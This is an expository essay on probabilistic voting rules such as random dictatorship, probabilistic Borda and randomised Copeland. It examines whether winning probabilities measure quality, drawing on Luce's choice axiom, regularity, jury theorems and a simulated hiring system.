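Even where the probabilities equal the strengths, an alternative with eight times the strength of another need not be eight times as good for anyone. In *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (Alipour and Goyal, 2026), each voter has a utility between 0 and 1 for every alternative, and the strength of an alternative with utility u is proportional to e^(βu). The higher β is, the more consistently voters rank the alternatives in order of utility.

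Under this formula, the ratio between two strengths is e raised to the power of β times the difference in utility, so a ratio of eight means a difference of about 2.08/β. If β is 2.08, the difference is 1, which is the distance from the worst possible alternative to the best. If β is 20.8, the difference is only 0.1. The strengths 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 could describe one excellent alternative and two worthless ones, or three alternatives that very consistent voters consider almost equally good. Ballots can't be used to distinguish these cases, because the probabilities depend only on β times the differences in utility.

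Adding the same amount to every utility also leaves the strengths unchanged. With β at 20.8, utilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.8 give the same strengths as utilities of 0.1, 0 and 0. A reader therefore can't tell from the strengths whether a group is choosing among good or bad options.

In *Choosing subsets*, Regenwetter and Grofman (1998) explain which comparisons different models allow. The weakest model they discuss requires only that the better of two alternatives be chosen at least half the time. It orders the alternatives, but the differences between their utilities are meaningless. In a stronger model, the probability of choosing one alternative over another rises with the difference between their utilities. One can then compare differences, but ratios of utilities are still meaningless because the scale has no natural zero.

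The Plackett–Luce model meets the stronger condition if utility is the logarithm of strength. So it makes sense to say that a voter is eight times as likely to rank a first as b, or that the gap in utility between a and b is larger than the gap between b and c. Calling a "eight times as good", however, treats a ratio of choice probabilities as a ratio of benefits. Zhao and colleagues' looser phrase, "much better", can be true of strengths, but applying it to benefits requires an estimate of how noisy the voters are.

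### A divided electorate

The argument so far assumes that all voters share one set of strengths. Zhao and colleagues' own system doesn't assume this. It calculates a voter's utility for an alternative from the attributes of both, so one voter may care mostly about a candidate's experience and another about communication skills.

In a large *uniform* electorate, every voter has strengths 0.455, 0.09 and 0.455 for a, b and c. In a large *split* electorate, half the voters have strengths 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and the other half have 0.01, 0.09 and 0.90. The average strength of a in the split electorate is (0.90 + 0.01)/2 = 0.455, so the expected shares of first choices are the same in both electorates.

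| | Uniform electorate | Split electorate |
|---|---|---|
| Random dictatorship | (0.455, 0.09, 0.455) | (0.455, 0.09, 0.455) |
| Probabilistic Borda | (0.445, 0.11, 0.445) | (0.335, 0.33, 0.335) |
| Share of voters who rank b last | 76% | 10% |
| Share of voters who rank a last | 12% | 45% |

In the uniform electorate, b is weak, and about three-quarters of the voters rank it last. In the split electorate, b is a compromise that most voters in each half rank second, behind their own favourite and ahead of the other half's. Random dictatorship can't reflect this difference because it ignores second and third places. Borda takes them into account and raises b's probability from 0.11 to 0.33.

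Randomised Copeland does not distinguish the two electorates if they are large enough. In the split electorate, a voter drawn at random prefers a to b with probability 0.5045, and c to b with the same probability. With tens of thousands of voters, b will usually lose both contests and get a winning probability of zero, as it does in the uniform electorate. But in a committee of twenty, b could easily win either contest.

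Whether Borda finds b's true quality in the split electorate depends on what quality means. Borda measures b's average rank. If quality means strength, the split electorate has no common value to measure. Under a single Plackett–Luce model, a's first-choice share divided by b's would have to equal the odds that a voter prefers a to b. In the uniform electorate both are about 5.06. In the split electorate the first-choice shares still give 5.06, but the pairwise odds are only about 1.02, so no single set of strengths can produce both.

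A group that has full rankings can also use this comparison as a check by calculating both ratios. If they differ by more than chance would explain, the group's winning probabilities aren't estimates of a shared strength.

One might instead treat the group as a noisy chooser, whose probability of picking a over b is the share of voters who prefer a. Sprumont starts from such pairwise probabilities and asks how to extend them to larger sets of alternatives. More than one extension treats the alternatives equally and is consistent with drawing at random from some collection of rankings, so pairwise votes alone don't determine what the group's probabilities for three alternatives should be.

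Pattanaik and Barrett, in *The Choice Axiom of Luce and Stochastic Social Decisions*, prove a stronger negative result. They require the choice probabilities of every voter, and of the group, to satisfy Luce's choice axiom, which says roughly that the relative chances of two alternatives don't depend on what else is available. They also require that adding alternatives never makes an existing one more likely to be chosen. Two further conditions link the voters to the group:

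- The group's probabilities for a pair of alternatives depend only on the voters' probabilities for that pair.
- If every voter chooses x over y with at least a certain probability, the group does so too.

With three or more alternatives, the only rules that meet all these conditions for every possible electorate copy one particular voter's probabilities. Averaging the voters' probabilities satisfies the two linking conditions, but the average can violate Luce's axiom, as the ratios 5.06 and 1.02 show. Even if each member of a group has strengths, the group may not have strengths of its own when all its members have a say. The group can still measure support and average rank, and also total welfare if its members' benefits are comparable.

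### Averaging the voters' own probabilities

The numbers 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 give more information about a voter's preferences than a ranking does, so a group might do better to collect such numbers directly. Intriligator's rule, from *A Probabilistic Model of Social Choice* (1973), averages them. *Settling the Score* (Elkind, Greger and colleagues, 2024) studies the same rule as a way to divide time or money. In one of its examples, one person at a conference wants to spend 75 percent of the time on research talks, 15 percent on panels and 10 percent on social events, while another wants 40, 35 and 25 percent. Both would submit the same ranking, but the average, 57.5, 25 and 17.5 percent, reflects how much time each wanted for each activity.

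Elkind and colleagues call one condition in Intriligator's proof, equal sensitivity to every voter's changes, "rather esoteric", and they note that Rice showed in 1977 that the proof was wrong and proposed a correction. They offer a different justification. With at least three alternatives, averaging is the only rule that satisfies these conditions:

- The result does not depend on which voter submitted which numbers.
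- If all voters give an alternative the same share, the group gives it that share.
- An alternative's share depends only on the shares that voters give to that alternative.

These conditions are appealing for a budget, but the rule has two well-known faults. Elkind and colleagues measure a voter's dissatisfaction by adding up the differences between the voter's ideal shares and the actual ones. On this measure, voters can gain by exaggerating. If one voter wants to divide a budget 70–30 between two projects and another wants 30–70, the average is 50–50. The first voter can claim to want 100–0, which moves the average to 65–35, much closer to that voter's true ideal.

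Averaging can also miss a change that would help one voter without making the others worse off. Suppose that three voters want the shares (0.7, 0, 0.3), (0.7, 0.3, 0) and (0.1, 0.9, 0). The average is (0.5, 0.4, 0.1). If the group moves the third alternative's 0.1 to the first, the shares become (0.6, 0.4, 0). The second voter's dissatisfaction falls from 0.4 to 0.2, while that of the other two stays at 0.8 and 1.0.

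Neither fault matters much if the group only wants an honest summary of its members' views. The quality reading has a more serious problem when the probabilities describe how people tend to choose, because averaging then treats people who choose more consistently as if they had stronger preferences. Suppose Ann prefers a to b by 0.8 on the utility scale and Ben prefers b to a by the same amount. Ann's choices are fairly consistent (β = 5), so she picks a with probability 0.98. Ben's are noisier (β = 1), so he picks a with probability 0.31. The average probability for a is about 0.65, even though their preferences are equal and opposite.

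A voter's probabilities can also be beliefs. A voter who gives 0.8 to a may be 80 percent sure that a is the right answer. Elkind and colleagues note that combining beliefs is a separate problem, and that researchers who study it use different conditions because they want to preserve what makes beliefs informative about the world.

### Votes as evidence of a right answer

The idea that votes carry information about a fact goes back to Condorcet's 1785 essay on majority decisions, in which he considered a jury deciding whether a defendant is guilty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, the *jury theorem* assumes that jurors judge independently and that each is correct with the same probability, above one half but below 1. The majority is then more likely to be right than any single juror, and its chance of being right approaches 1 as the jury grows.

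If each juror is right with probability 0.6, a majority of three is right with probability 0.648, and a majority of 101 with probability about 0.98. Drawing a winner in proportion to the votes is the same as drawing one juror's verdict at random, so it gives the right answer with probability 0.6, however large the jury is. On this view, a proportional draw ignores most of the evidence. But Fishburn and Gehrlein (1977), in *Towards a Theory of Elections with Probabilistic Preferences*, compared proportional draws with simple majority for voters whose choices are uncertain, and found that each has attractive properties that the other lacks.

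An alternative's vote share isn't the probability that it is correct either. Suppose a and b are equally likely to be correct before anyone votes, and each voter is right with probability 0.6. Every vote for a multiplies the odds that a is correct by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and every vote for b divides them by 1.5. After a vote of 6 to 4 for a, the odds are 1.5² = 2.25, so a is correct with probability 0.69. After a vote of 60 to 40, the odds are 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300, and the probability is 0.9997. In both votes, a wins with probability 0.6 under random dictatorship and probabilistic Borda, and with probability 1 under randomised Copeland.

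The voters' reliability matters just as much. If each voter is right with probability 0.51, a 60 to 40 vote for *a* means that *a* is correct with a probability of only about 0.69. To find the probability of being right, a group must therefore know or estimate how reliable its members are and how independently they judge. A proportional rule's formula includes neither of these factors.

The probability that an alternative is best depends on both how much better it is than the others and how much evidence there is, so even a correctly calculated probability does not measure how good the alternative is. If a million voters share strengths of 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33, their ballots put the probability that the first alternative is the strongest close to 1, although it is barely stronger than the others. If the strengths are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the first alternative is much stronger, and a few hundred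 ballots are enough to bring the probability close to 1.

The alternative most likely to be the best can be a worse choice than another. Suppose a company scores job candidates from 0 to 100 for how well they would do the work. One candidate would certainly score 70. Another would score 71 with probability 0.6 and 0 with probability 0.4. The second candidate is more likely to be the best, with probability 0.6, but has an expected score of only 42.6. A third candidate who would certainly score 69 has no chance of being the best, yet is almost as good as the first.

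## Winning probabilities when the voters' preferences are uncertain

In most of the examples so far, the ballots are already in, and the only chance is in the official's draw of the winner. Zhao and colleagues designed a hiring system that estimates how likely each decider is to submit each ranking, without using the actual ballots. Its winning probabilities therefore combine chance in the rule with uncertainty about the ballots.

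### Shares and confidence

Suppose 101 voters will choose between a and b, and each prefers a with probability 0.6, independently of the others. By the same arithmetic as for Condorcet's jurors, a wins with probability 0.6 under random dictatorship or probabilistic Borda, and with probability about 0.98 under simple majority.

The 0.6 is the expected fraction of voters who prefer a, and the 0.98 is the degree of confidence that more than half the voters will prefer a. Adding voters changes only the 0.98.

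| Number of voters | Expected share for a | Probability that a wins a majority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 11 | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| 101 | 0.6 | 0.98 |
| 1,001 | 0.6 | more than 0.999 |

The phrase "winning probability" can refer to either. With two alternatives, randomised Copeland elects the majority's choice, so in the third row *a* wins with probability 0.98, compared with 0.6 under probabilistic Borda.

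An alternative's probability of winning also depends on whether the voters' preferences are correlated. Voters can influence one another, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains that even people who never communicate tend to be right or wrong together if they rely on the same evidence. Suppose a news story will appear before the vote. With probability 1/2 it favours a, and each of the 101 voters then prefers a with probability 0.8. Otherwise it favours b, and each prefers a with probability 0.4. The expected share of voters who prefer a is still 0.6, but a wins a majority with probability of only about 0.51, because the outcome depends almost entirely on which alternative the story favours.

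Election forecasters publish both kinds of number. Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020), in *Projecting Confidence*, give the formula that connects them for two candidates. If a forecast puts a candidate's vote share at μ, with a standard deviation of σ, the candidate wins with probability

1 − Φ((0.5 − μ)/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. A forecast share of 55 percent corresponds to an 87 percent chance of winning if σ is about 4.4 percentage points, and to a 99 percent chance if σ is 2 points.

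People confuse a candidate's chance of winning with their share of the vote. Westwood and colleagues showed 4,151 members of a survey panel a forecast for an invented Senate race. Those who read that a candidate would get 55 percent of the vote expected 56.5 percent on average, while those who read that the candidate had an 87 percent chance of winning expected 64.6 percent. Among participants who saw only a chance of winning, 8.6 percent gave a vote share within one point of it. A hiring committee could make the opposite mistake if it saw a share of 0.8 beside a candidate's name and read it as near-certainty.

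With more alternatives, the one with the highest expected score may have no chance of getting the top score. *Most Expected Winner* (Ping and Stoyanovich, 2023) describes a single voter whose ranking will be bacd, cabd or dabc, each with probability 1/3. Alternative a always comes second, so its expected Borda score is 2. The expected scores of b, c and d are 5/3, 4/3 and 1. Alternative a therefore has the highest winning probability under probabilistic Borda, 1/3, even though it never gets the top score. Anyone who wants a dependable alternative will prefer the expected score, but a gambler betting on which alternative will get the top score needs the probability that each one does.

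Ping and Stoyanovich also give a plurality example with two voters, in which a is more likely than b to be a winner (0.7 against 0.65) but has a lower expected score (0.7 against 0.8). The two measures disagree only because each tie counts as a full win for both alternatives. If a coin toss breaks ties, a wins with probability 0.35 and b with probability 0.40, as under random dictatorship.

### The expected-score theorem

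When the ballots are uncertain, an alternative's winning probability is its average over all possible profiles, weighted by how likely each one is. Ten alternatives allow 3,628,800 rankings, so five voters can produce about 6 × 10³² profiles. Zhao and colleagues proved that an alternative's winning probability is proportional to its total expected score, which is the sum of the scores each voter is expected to give it, so there is no need to go through every profile.

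The proof is short:

1. In a particular profile P, alternative x wins with probability s(x, P)/M, where s(x, P) is its score and M is the sum of all the alternatives' scores.
2. Its overall winning probability is therefore the sum, over all profiles, of Pr(P) × s(x, P)/M.
3. If M is the same in every profile, one can take it outside the sum. What remains is the expected score of x, divided by M.
4. If the score of x is a sum of contributions from the voters, its expected value is the sum of the expected contributions.

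Zhao and colleagues assume that the voters' rankings are independent, but these steps are valid without that assumption. The expected value of a sum equals the sum of the expected values even when the terms are correlated, which is why the news story left the share at 0.6.

For plurality, a voter's expected contribution to x is the probability that the voter ranks x first, and M is the number of voters, n. The winning probability is the average of these first-choice probabilities:

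p(x) = (1/n) × (sum over voters j of Pr(j ranks x first)).

For Borda, which counts pairwise preferences, the expected contribution is the sum, over the rivals y, of the probability that the voter prefers x to y:

p(x) = 2/(n m(m−1)) × (sum over voters j and rivals y of Pr(j prefers x to y)).

The proof in the paper tracks this with one bin for each rival of x. It adds each ranking's probability to the bin of every rival that x beats in that ranking. If x is in place k, the probability is added to m−k bins, which is also the number of Borda points the ranking gives x.

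Both formulas are easy to use with the Plackett–Luce model, in which each voter has a strength for every alternative. For example, one voter's strengths for a, b and c might be 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and another's 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6.

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| First decider, expected Borda score | 1.524 | 1.083 | 0.393 |
| Second decider, expected Borda score | 0.750 | 0.750 | 1.500 |
| Probabilistic Borda | 0.379 | 0.306 | 0.315 |
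| Random dictatorship | 0.400 | 0.250 | 0.350 |

The first decider prefers a to b with probability 0.6/0.9 and a to c with probability 0.6/0.7, which add up to 1.524. With ten alternatives, the calculation requires only 45 such pairwise probabilities per decider, or 225 for five deciders.

A similar shortcut works for some methods that produce a ranking. In *Optimal Aggregation of Uncertain Preferences*, Procaccia and Shah consider voters who are unsure of their own preferences, and look for the group ranking that disagrees with the voters' rankings on the fewest pairs on average. They prove that it is enough to ask each voter questions such as "how likely is it that you prefer x to y?", because the number of disagreements also adds up over voters and pairs. They also show that treating uncertain voters as certain can lead to a worse result, and this can happen with lotteries too. If two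 voters each prefer a to b with probability 0.55 and a third certainly prefers b, a should win with probability 0.37 under random dictatorship. If the first two have to submit definite ballots and follow their leanings, a wins with probability 0.67.

The theorem also implies that you can't tell from a lottery whether the voters disagree or are undecided. If 60 of 100 voters certainly prefer a and 40 certainly prefer b, a wins with probability 0.6. The same is true if all 100 are undecided and each has a 0.6 probability of preferring a.

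### When the theorem fails

The third step requires the scores to have the same total in every profile, and the fourth requires them to add up over voters. All positional scoring rules meet both conditions. Zhao and colleagues state the theorem for voting rules in general and mention randomised versions of Copeland, range voting (in which voters give numerical grades) and approval voting, but none of these three rules meets both.

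Copeland meets only the first. Its scores always add up to the number of pairs, but a voter's contribution to them can't be calculated from that voter's ballot alone, because one more vote for x against y matters only if it changes the majority. With three voters who each prefer a to b with probability 0.6, a's expected Copeland score is 0.648, the probability that at least two of them prefer it. Someone might apply the theorem anyway by computing Copeland scores for each voter as if that voter were the whole electorate. This would give 0.6, the same as probabilistic Borda, because Copeland and Borda scores are identical on a single ranking.

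One can still compute the Copeland lottery pair by pair. For each rival y, x's expected score is the probability that a majority prefers x to y, plus half the probability of a tie. If the voters are independent and voter t prefers x to y with probability q, the probability N(t, k) that exactly k of the first t voters prefer x is

N(t, k) = q × N(t−1, k−1) + (1−q) × N(t−1, k).

This needs the independence that the theorem could do without.

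Approval voting fails the first condition. Suppose that a single voter approves either only a or both a and b, with equal chances. In the first case a wins for certain, and in the second a and b each win with probability 1/2, so the correct lottery is (3/4, 1/4). But dividing the expected scores, 1 and 1/2, by their total gives (2/3, 1/3). The formula overstates b's probability because the voter approves b only when the total score is larger. The error shrinks as the number of independent voters grows, because the total then varies less relative to its size. With five such voters a's correct probability is 0.682, and with a hundred it is 0.667. If every voter had to approve the same number of alternatives, the rule would be positional and the theorem would hold.

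Uncertain turnout causes the same problem even under plurality. If one voter certainly votes for a and another votes for b with probability 1/2 and otherwise stays home, the correct lottery is again (3/4, 1/4), but normalizing the expected scores again gives (2/3, 1/3).

Under random turnout, an alternative's expected score is easy to calculate by multiplying the points each voter would give it by the probability that the voter takes part, then adding up the results. Its chance of having the top score is often much harder to find. Imber and Kimelfeld (2021), in *Probabilistic Inference of Winners in Elections by Independent Random Voters*, give a fast exact method for plurality but prove that the problem is #P-hard for Borda. This means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions are easy to check, and nobody knows a fast exact method for that. Simulating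 many elections can still estimate the chance to within a small margin. Ping and Stoyanovich prove that even expected plurality scores are hard to compute if voters reveal only some of their pairwise preferences and every ranking consistent with these is equally likely.

### Choosing which questions to ask

The hiring system needs the deciders' utilities to use the theorem. Zhao and colleagues assume that a single table of coefficients links any voter's attributes to any alternative's. Because the table is the same for everyone and the system has the deciders' attributes, it can also use an ordinary employee's answer to help estimate the deciders' utilities.

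Each question asks one employee to rank their top k out of l alternatives. The system starts with some data and then repeats the following steps until it can't afford another question:

- It estimates the coefficients from the answers so far, along with the uncertainty of the estimates.
- For every available question, it calculates how much information the answer should add on average, and divides this by the question's cost.
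- It asks the question with the highest result, records the answer and deducts the cost from the budget.

It then applies the chosen voting rule to the deciders' estimated preferences. Looking only one question ahead keeps the calculation manageable, but according to the paper, such a method can do arbitrarily worse than one that plans further ahead.

Two standard measures of information summarise how precisely the data determine all the coefficients. Zhao and colleagues add a third, *minimum pairwise certainty*. It is the smallest value, across all deciders and pairs of alternatives, of the estimated difference in utility divided by the standard deviation of that estimate. A question scores well on this measure if it should make the least certain comparison more certain.

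To set the costs, the researchers paid 408 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to rank New York hotels by guest rating, price and travel times to Times Square and the nearest airport. A full ranking of l hotels took about 5.33 × l seconds. Ranking the top k of ten took about 32.25 + 1.38 × k seconds, so most of the time went into reading the list, and asking for a longer ranking added little time. At the workers' average pay of $3.16 an hour, a full ranking of ten cost about 4.7 cents, and a comparison of two hotels about 0.9 cents. The researchers used the hotel rankings only to time and price the questions.

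A simulation tested the system with ten alternatives, five deciders and twenty other employees, and the results were averaged over 400 trials. The computer generated everyone's attributes, the true coefficients and the answers. Each trial began with 50 random pairwise comparisons and a budget of $0.90, enough for 19 full rankings. The error was the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the alternatives' winning probabilities in the estimated lottery and in the lottery that the true coefficients imply.

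All three information measures performed about equally well, and all did better than random questions. Reaching an error of 0.064 cost 20% less with minimum pairwise certainty than with random questions under random dictatorship, and 23.5% less under probabilistic Borda. However, an error of 0.064 is 7% of the largest error that a guess of equal chances could make under random dictatorship, and 23% under probabilistic Borda.

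The savings are good evidence that well-chosen questions help to estimate the lottery when people answer as the model predicts. The simulated employees followed the same Plackett–Luce model that the system was fitting, so the test couldn't show what happens when real employees don't follow it. The final lottery also doesn't show how good the estimate is. A candidate's winning probability of 0.4 could be based on fifty answers or five thousand, so a committee would also need a margin of error.

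None of this tests whether a candidate with a higher winning probability is better. Even with a system that made no errors, someone would still have to choose the voting rule, and that choice can affect which candidate comes first. Ping and Stoyanovich computed expected scores from the film ratings of 6,040 people, and *American Beauty* came first under plurality but *Star Wars* did under Borda. Zhao and colleagues could have compared the winning probabilities with the deciders' true utilities, which the simulation had generated. For real candidates, a test would need a measure that doesn't come from the votes, such as the later job performance of the people hired.

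## What happens when alternatives are added, removed or copied

A group can also use the ballots alone to test whether winning probabilities measure quality. It can remove one alternative from every ranking, apply the rule again and compare the results. If b's probability is twice c's because b is twice as good, it should still be twice c's after a is removed.

### Luce's choice axiom

Duncan Luce, one of the two namesakes of the Plackett–Luce model, turned this idea into an exact condition in 1957. Let p(x, A) be the probability of x when A is the set of available alternatives, and let B be a smaller set that contains x. *Luce's choice axiom* is the equation

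p(x, A) = p(x, B) × p(B, A),

where p(B, A) is the total probability of B's members when all of A is available. Choosing x from A is then like first choosing the group B and afterwards choosing x within it. The same equation holds for any other alternative y in B. Dividing one equation by the other cancels p(B, A), so the ratio between the probabilities of x and y is the same in every set that contains both.

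If all the probabilities are positive, the axiom holds exactly when each alternative x has a fixed positive score v(x) and p(x, A) is v(x) divided by the sum of the scores in A. Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg and colleagues (2021) credit this theorem to Luce in *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality*. The sum cancels in the ratio of two alternatives' probabilities, so that ratio is the same in every set that contains both. Conversely, if the axiom holds, each alternative's probability in the full set can serve as its score, and these scores give the right probabilities for every smaller set.

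Interpreting winning probability as quality requires scores like these, which belong to the alternatives themselves. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024), in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule for an Arbitrary Collection*, show that when choice data cover every pair, the scores are unique except for a common multiplier, so their ratios are meaningful. Scores from different elections are comparable if the elections share an alternative. If a is twice as likely to win as b in one election, and b is three times as likely to win as d in another, a's score is six times d's. Without a shared alternative or a chain of elections connecting the two, the scores can't be compared, so even under Luce's axiom a probability of 0.8 does not mean the same thing in two unrelated elections.

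Every proportional rule divides scores by their total, but most recalculate the scores when an alternative is removed. The table shows what happens to the five-voter profile, in which two voters have the ranking abc, two have bca and one has cab.

| Ratio | Random dictatorship, all three available | Probabilistic Borda, all three available | Either rule, only these two available |
|---|---|---|---|
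| a to b | 2:2 | 5:6 | 3:2 |
| b to c | 2:1 | 6:4 | 4:1 |
| a to c | 2:1 | 5:4 | 2:3 |

Removing c breaks a tie between a and b under random dictatorship. Under probabilistic Borda it reverses their order, although no voter has changed how they rank the two. Removing b reverses the order of a and c under both rules. Removing c has a larger effect under randomised Copeland, where it raises a's winning probability from 1/3 to 1 and lowers b's from 1/3 to 0.

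No choice of scores could have prevented this. With fixed scores, the odds of a over b, b over c and c over a would be v(a)/v(b), v(b)/v(c) and v(c)/v(a), which multiply to 1. This is a form of what Alós-Ferrer and Mihm call Luce's product rule. On the five ballots the product is 3/2 × 4 × 3/2 = 9. In any majority cycle all the odds are above 1, so their product is too. A rule that chooses between two alternatives with probabilities equal to their shares of the vote therefore violates the axiom whenever there is a cycle.

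No anonymous and neutral rule can satisfy Luce's axiom on every profile if it gives a two-to-one majority any advantage. Suppose three voters have the rankings abc, bca and cab. The rule must give each alternative a probability of 1/3, because their positions in the profile are symmetric. If c is removed, two of the three voters prefer a to b, but Luce's axiom requires a and b to keep equal chances.

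A group could avoid recalculating scores when an alternative withdraws by giving the remaining alternatives winning probabilities in proportion to their original scores. If c withdraws after the five voters have cast their ballots, a gets 5/11 and b gets 6/11. This method keeps the ratio between their probabilities constant. But b is more likely to win even though three of the five voters prefer a, and if c had withdrawn before the vote, a would have led by 3 to 2.

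Random dictatorship passes the test when all voters share the same Plackett–Luce strengths. If those strengths are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 for a, b and c, the expected first-choice shares of a and b are in the ratio 8:1 whether or not c is available. Probabilistic Borda can fail even when voters share the same strengths. In this example, the ratio of the expected winning probabilities of a and b is about 2.9:1 with c and 8:1 without it.

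The theorem about fixed scores assumes no probability is zero. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove that without this assumption, Luce's axiom describes a choice in two stages. A consistent preference first determines the best available alternatives, which may be tied, and fixed scores then divide the probability among them. For example, suppose every voter ranks 1 first, 2 second and 3 third. Under random dictatorship, alternative 2 has probability 0 while 1 is available and probability 1 once 1 is removed. This satisfies the axiom, so an alternative with probability 0 may still be excellent, because the zero shows only that something better was available.

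### Quality relative to the ballot

A defender of the quality reading can reply that c's presence ought to make a difference. Nehring (2018), in *Ordinally Efficient and Reliable Social Choice*, sees nothing questionable in principle about a choice that changes when an unchosen alternative is removed, because that alternative can provide information about the others. Two of the five ballots rank b above a with c in between, while the other three rank a immediately above b. This may indicate that the two voters who prefer b have the stronger preference. Borda scoring treats the ballots that way, since b leads a by two points on each of the two ballots and a leads b by one point on each of the other three.

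How much an added alternative reveals depends on what it is. In Nehring's example, a majority prefers project b to project a. Someone then adds several slightly worse versions of a. Everyone prefers a to these versions, but a's supporters prefer them to b. If a new version is just a with a few pennies thrown away, anyone could have predicted how the voters would rank it, so adding it gives no reason to favour a. If an observer knows the projects only as labels, a's better record than b's against the new ones might count slightly in its favour. The ballots are identical in the two cases, so the Borda scores are too. With enough versions added, Borda puts a ahead of b however few supporters a has.

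Accepting the reply also changes what the probability describes. The 2/5 that b gets from probabilistic Borda then describes b's standing among a, b and c, so a hiring committee can't keep using it after c takes another job. Multiplying by m/2 to correct for the number of alternatives, m, does not help, because b still scores higher than a when c is included (0.6 to 0.5) and lower when c is removed (0.4 to 0.6).

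Sprumont quotes two practical reasons that Young gave in 1995 for basing a decision only on preferences among the available alternatives. If other preferences count too, people can manipulate the result by introducing extraneous alternatives, and voters can't choose sensibly within a limited range without worrying about everything outside it. Measuring relative quality is reasonable when the list of alternatives is given, as when only three firms can build a bridge, but much less so when someone with an interest in the result writes the list.

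### Regularity

A weaker condition, *regularity*, lets the ratios change but requires that adding an alternative never raise the winning probability of another. As Pattanaik and Barrett show, regularity follows from Luce's axiom when no choice between two alternatives is certain. Under the axiom, an alternative's probability in the larger set equals its probability in the smaller set multiplied by a number no greater than 1.

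Random dictatorship is regular because each voter either keeps their old favourite or switches to the newcomer. Plurality with a coin toss for ties violates regularity. When the five voters choose only between a and b, a wins by three votes to two. Adding c takes one vote from a, so a and b tie and b's probability rises from 0 to 1/2.

Probabilistic Borda violates regularity even when all voters agree. In Sprumont's example, every voter ranks alternative 1 first, 2 second and 3 third. Against 1 alone, 2 gets no points and never wins. When 3 is added, 2 gets one of each voter's three points and wins with probability 1/3, while 1's probability falls from 1 to 2/3. These probabilities accurately reflect average rank, since 2 now ranks above one of its two rivals, but they are hard to defend as a way to pick a winner, because a third of the time the group gets an alternative that everyone likes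 less than 1.

A positional rule is regular exactly when no place's share of a voter's points grows as the list gets longer. Borda is not regular, because second place gets none of the points with two alternatives and a third of them with three. Under the harmonic rule, which gives 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, second place's share falls from 1/3 with two alternatives to 3/11 with three. Ghasemi, Seddighin and Seddighin (2026) prove in *Distortion in Online Voting* that the harmonic rule and random dictatorship are both regular.

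Ghasemi and colleagues use regularity to solve a problem in which job applicants arrive one at a time. After each interview, the committee must either keep its current choice or replace that person with the newcomer, and it can't go back to anyone it has rejected. They prove that a regular rule whose result does not depend on the order of arrival can be carried out this way, so that at every stage each applicant has the same winning probability as if everyone seen so far had applied together.

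Suppose that applicants a, b and c arrive in that order and the five voters use random dictatorship. After two interviews, the committee holds a with probability 3/5 and b with probability 2/5. With all three available, the probabilities should be 2/5 for a, 2/5 for b and 1/5 for c. If the committee holds b when c arrives, it keeps b. If it holds a, it keeps a with probability 2/3 and otherwise switches to c. Applicant a ends up with 3/5 × 2/3 = 2/5, and c gets the remaining 1/5. Probabilistic Borda can't work this way. With the unanimous voters, the committee would have to reject 2 in favour of 1 at the second interview, then give 2 a chance of 1/3 when 3 arrived, even though it had already rejected 2.

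### From pairwise votes to larger sets

Sprumont studies a stronger requirement, *stochastic rationalisability*. A rule's lotteries over different sets of alternatives meet it if they could all come from drawing a complete ranking at random, with the same probabilities whatever is available, and choosing the highest-ranked available alternative. Random dictatorship meets this requirement by definition, because it draws one voter's ranking at random. The requirement implies regularity, because adding an alternative can never move another to the top of a ranking.

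Sprumont assumes that, for each pair of alternatives x and y, the group knows only the share of voters who prefer x to y. An *extension rule* uses these shares to choose a lottery for every larger set. When there are only two alternatives, it must give each one a winning probability equal to its share of the votes. Probabilistic Borda is an extension rule. Sprumont's first theorem is that some extension rule is both neutral and stochastically rationalisable.

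More than one such rule exists because different electorates can have the same pairwise shares. Suppose half the voters in one electorate rank the alternatives 123 and half rank them 321. In a second electorate, half rank them 132 and half rank them 231. Every pairwise vote is tied in both. Yet random dictatorship gives probabilities of (1/2, 0, 1/2) in the first and (1/2, 1/2, 0) in the second, and we can't tell from the pairwise shares which is right.

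Sprumont's second theorem uses this ambiguity. It concerns two conditions:

- When all voters have the same ranking, the rule chooses the best available alternative for certain.
- When two electorates merge, each lottery for the combined electorate is the average of the two original lotteries, weighted by the numbers of voters. Sprumont calls this *linearity*.

With three or more alternatives, no extension rule can be linear and always choose a unanimous electorate's best alternative. Together, these conditions require the lottery (1/2, 0, 1/2) for two voters with rankings 123 and 321, and (1/2, 1/2, 0) for two voters with rankings 132 and 231. But the pairwise shares are identical, so an extension rule must return the same lottery for both pairs. Probabilistic Borda is linear, so it cannot always choose a unanimous electorate's best alternative. Sprumont also considers a related condition,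 that an electorate lying between two others should get a result between theirs. No extension rule can satisfy this condition and always choose a unanimous electorate's best alternative, and the proof uses only unanimous electorates.

The third theorem is that, with four or more alternatives, no extension rule can be regular and also satisfy *independence of irrelevant comparisons*. This condition requires the lottery for a set to depend only on the pairwise shares within that set.

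For the proof, suppose that the voters are evenly split on every pair among 1, 2 and 3. Alternative 4 beats 2 and 3 with 90 percent of the vote but gets 40 percent against 1. When all four are available, regularity limits 2 and 3 to 0.1 each, and 4 to 0.4. Alternative 1 must therefore have at least 0.4, and removing 4 can't lower its probability. If 2 or 3 beat 4 instead, the same argument would give that alternative at least 0.4 among the first three. The votes among 1, 2 and 3 are the same in all three cases, so independence requires the same lottery in each, but its probabilities would add up to at least 1.2.

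The conflicts over linearity and independence disappear if the voters' rankings have enough structure. Sprumont's fourth and fifth theorems cover domains the paper calls *sequentially binary*, in which one can build every permitted ranking from the bottom up through a series of two-way choices. The best-known example is the domain of *single-peaked* preferences, where the alternatives lie on a line, such as budgets from low to high, and each voter likes an alternative less the further it lies from their favourite in either direction. If the rankings all come from a sequentially binary domain, only one stochastically rationalisable extension is consistent with that domain, and it satisfies linearity and independence.

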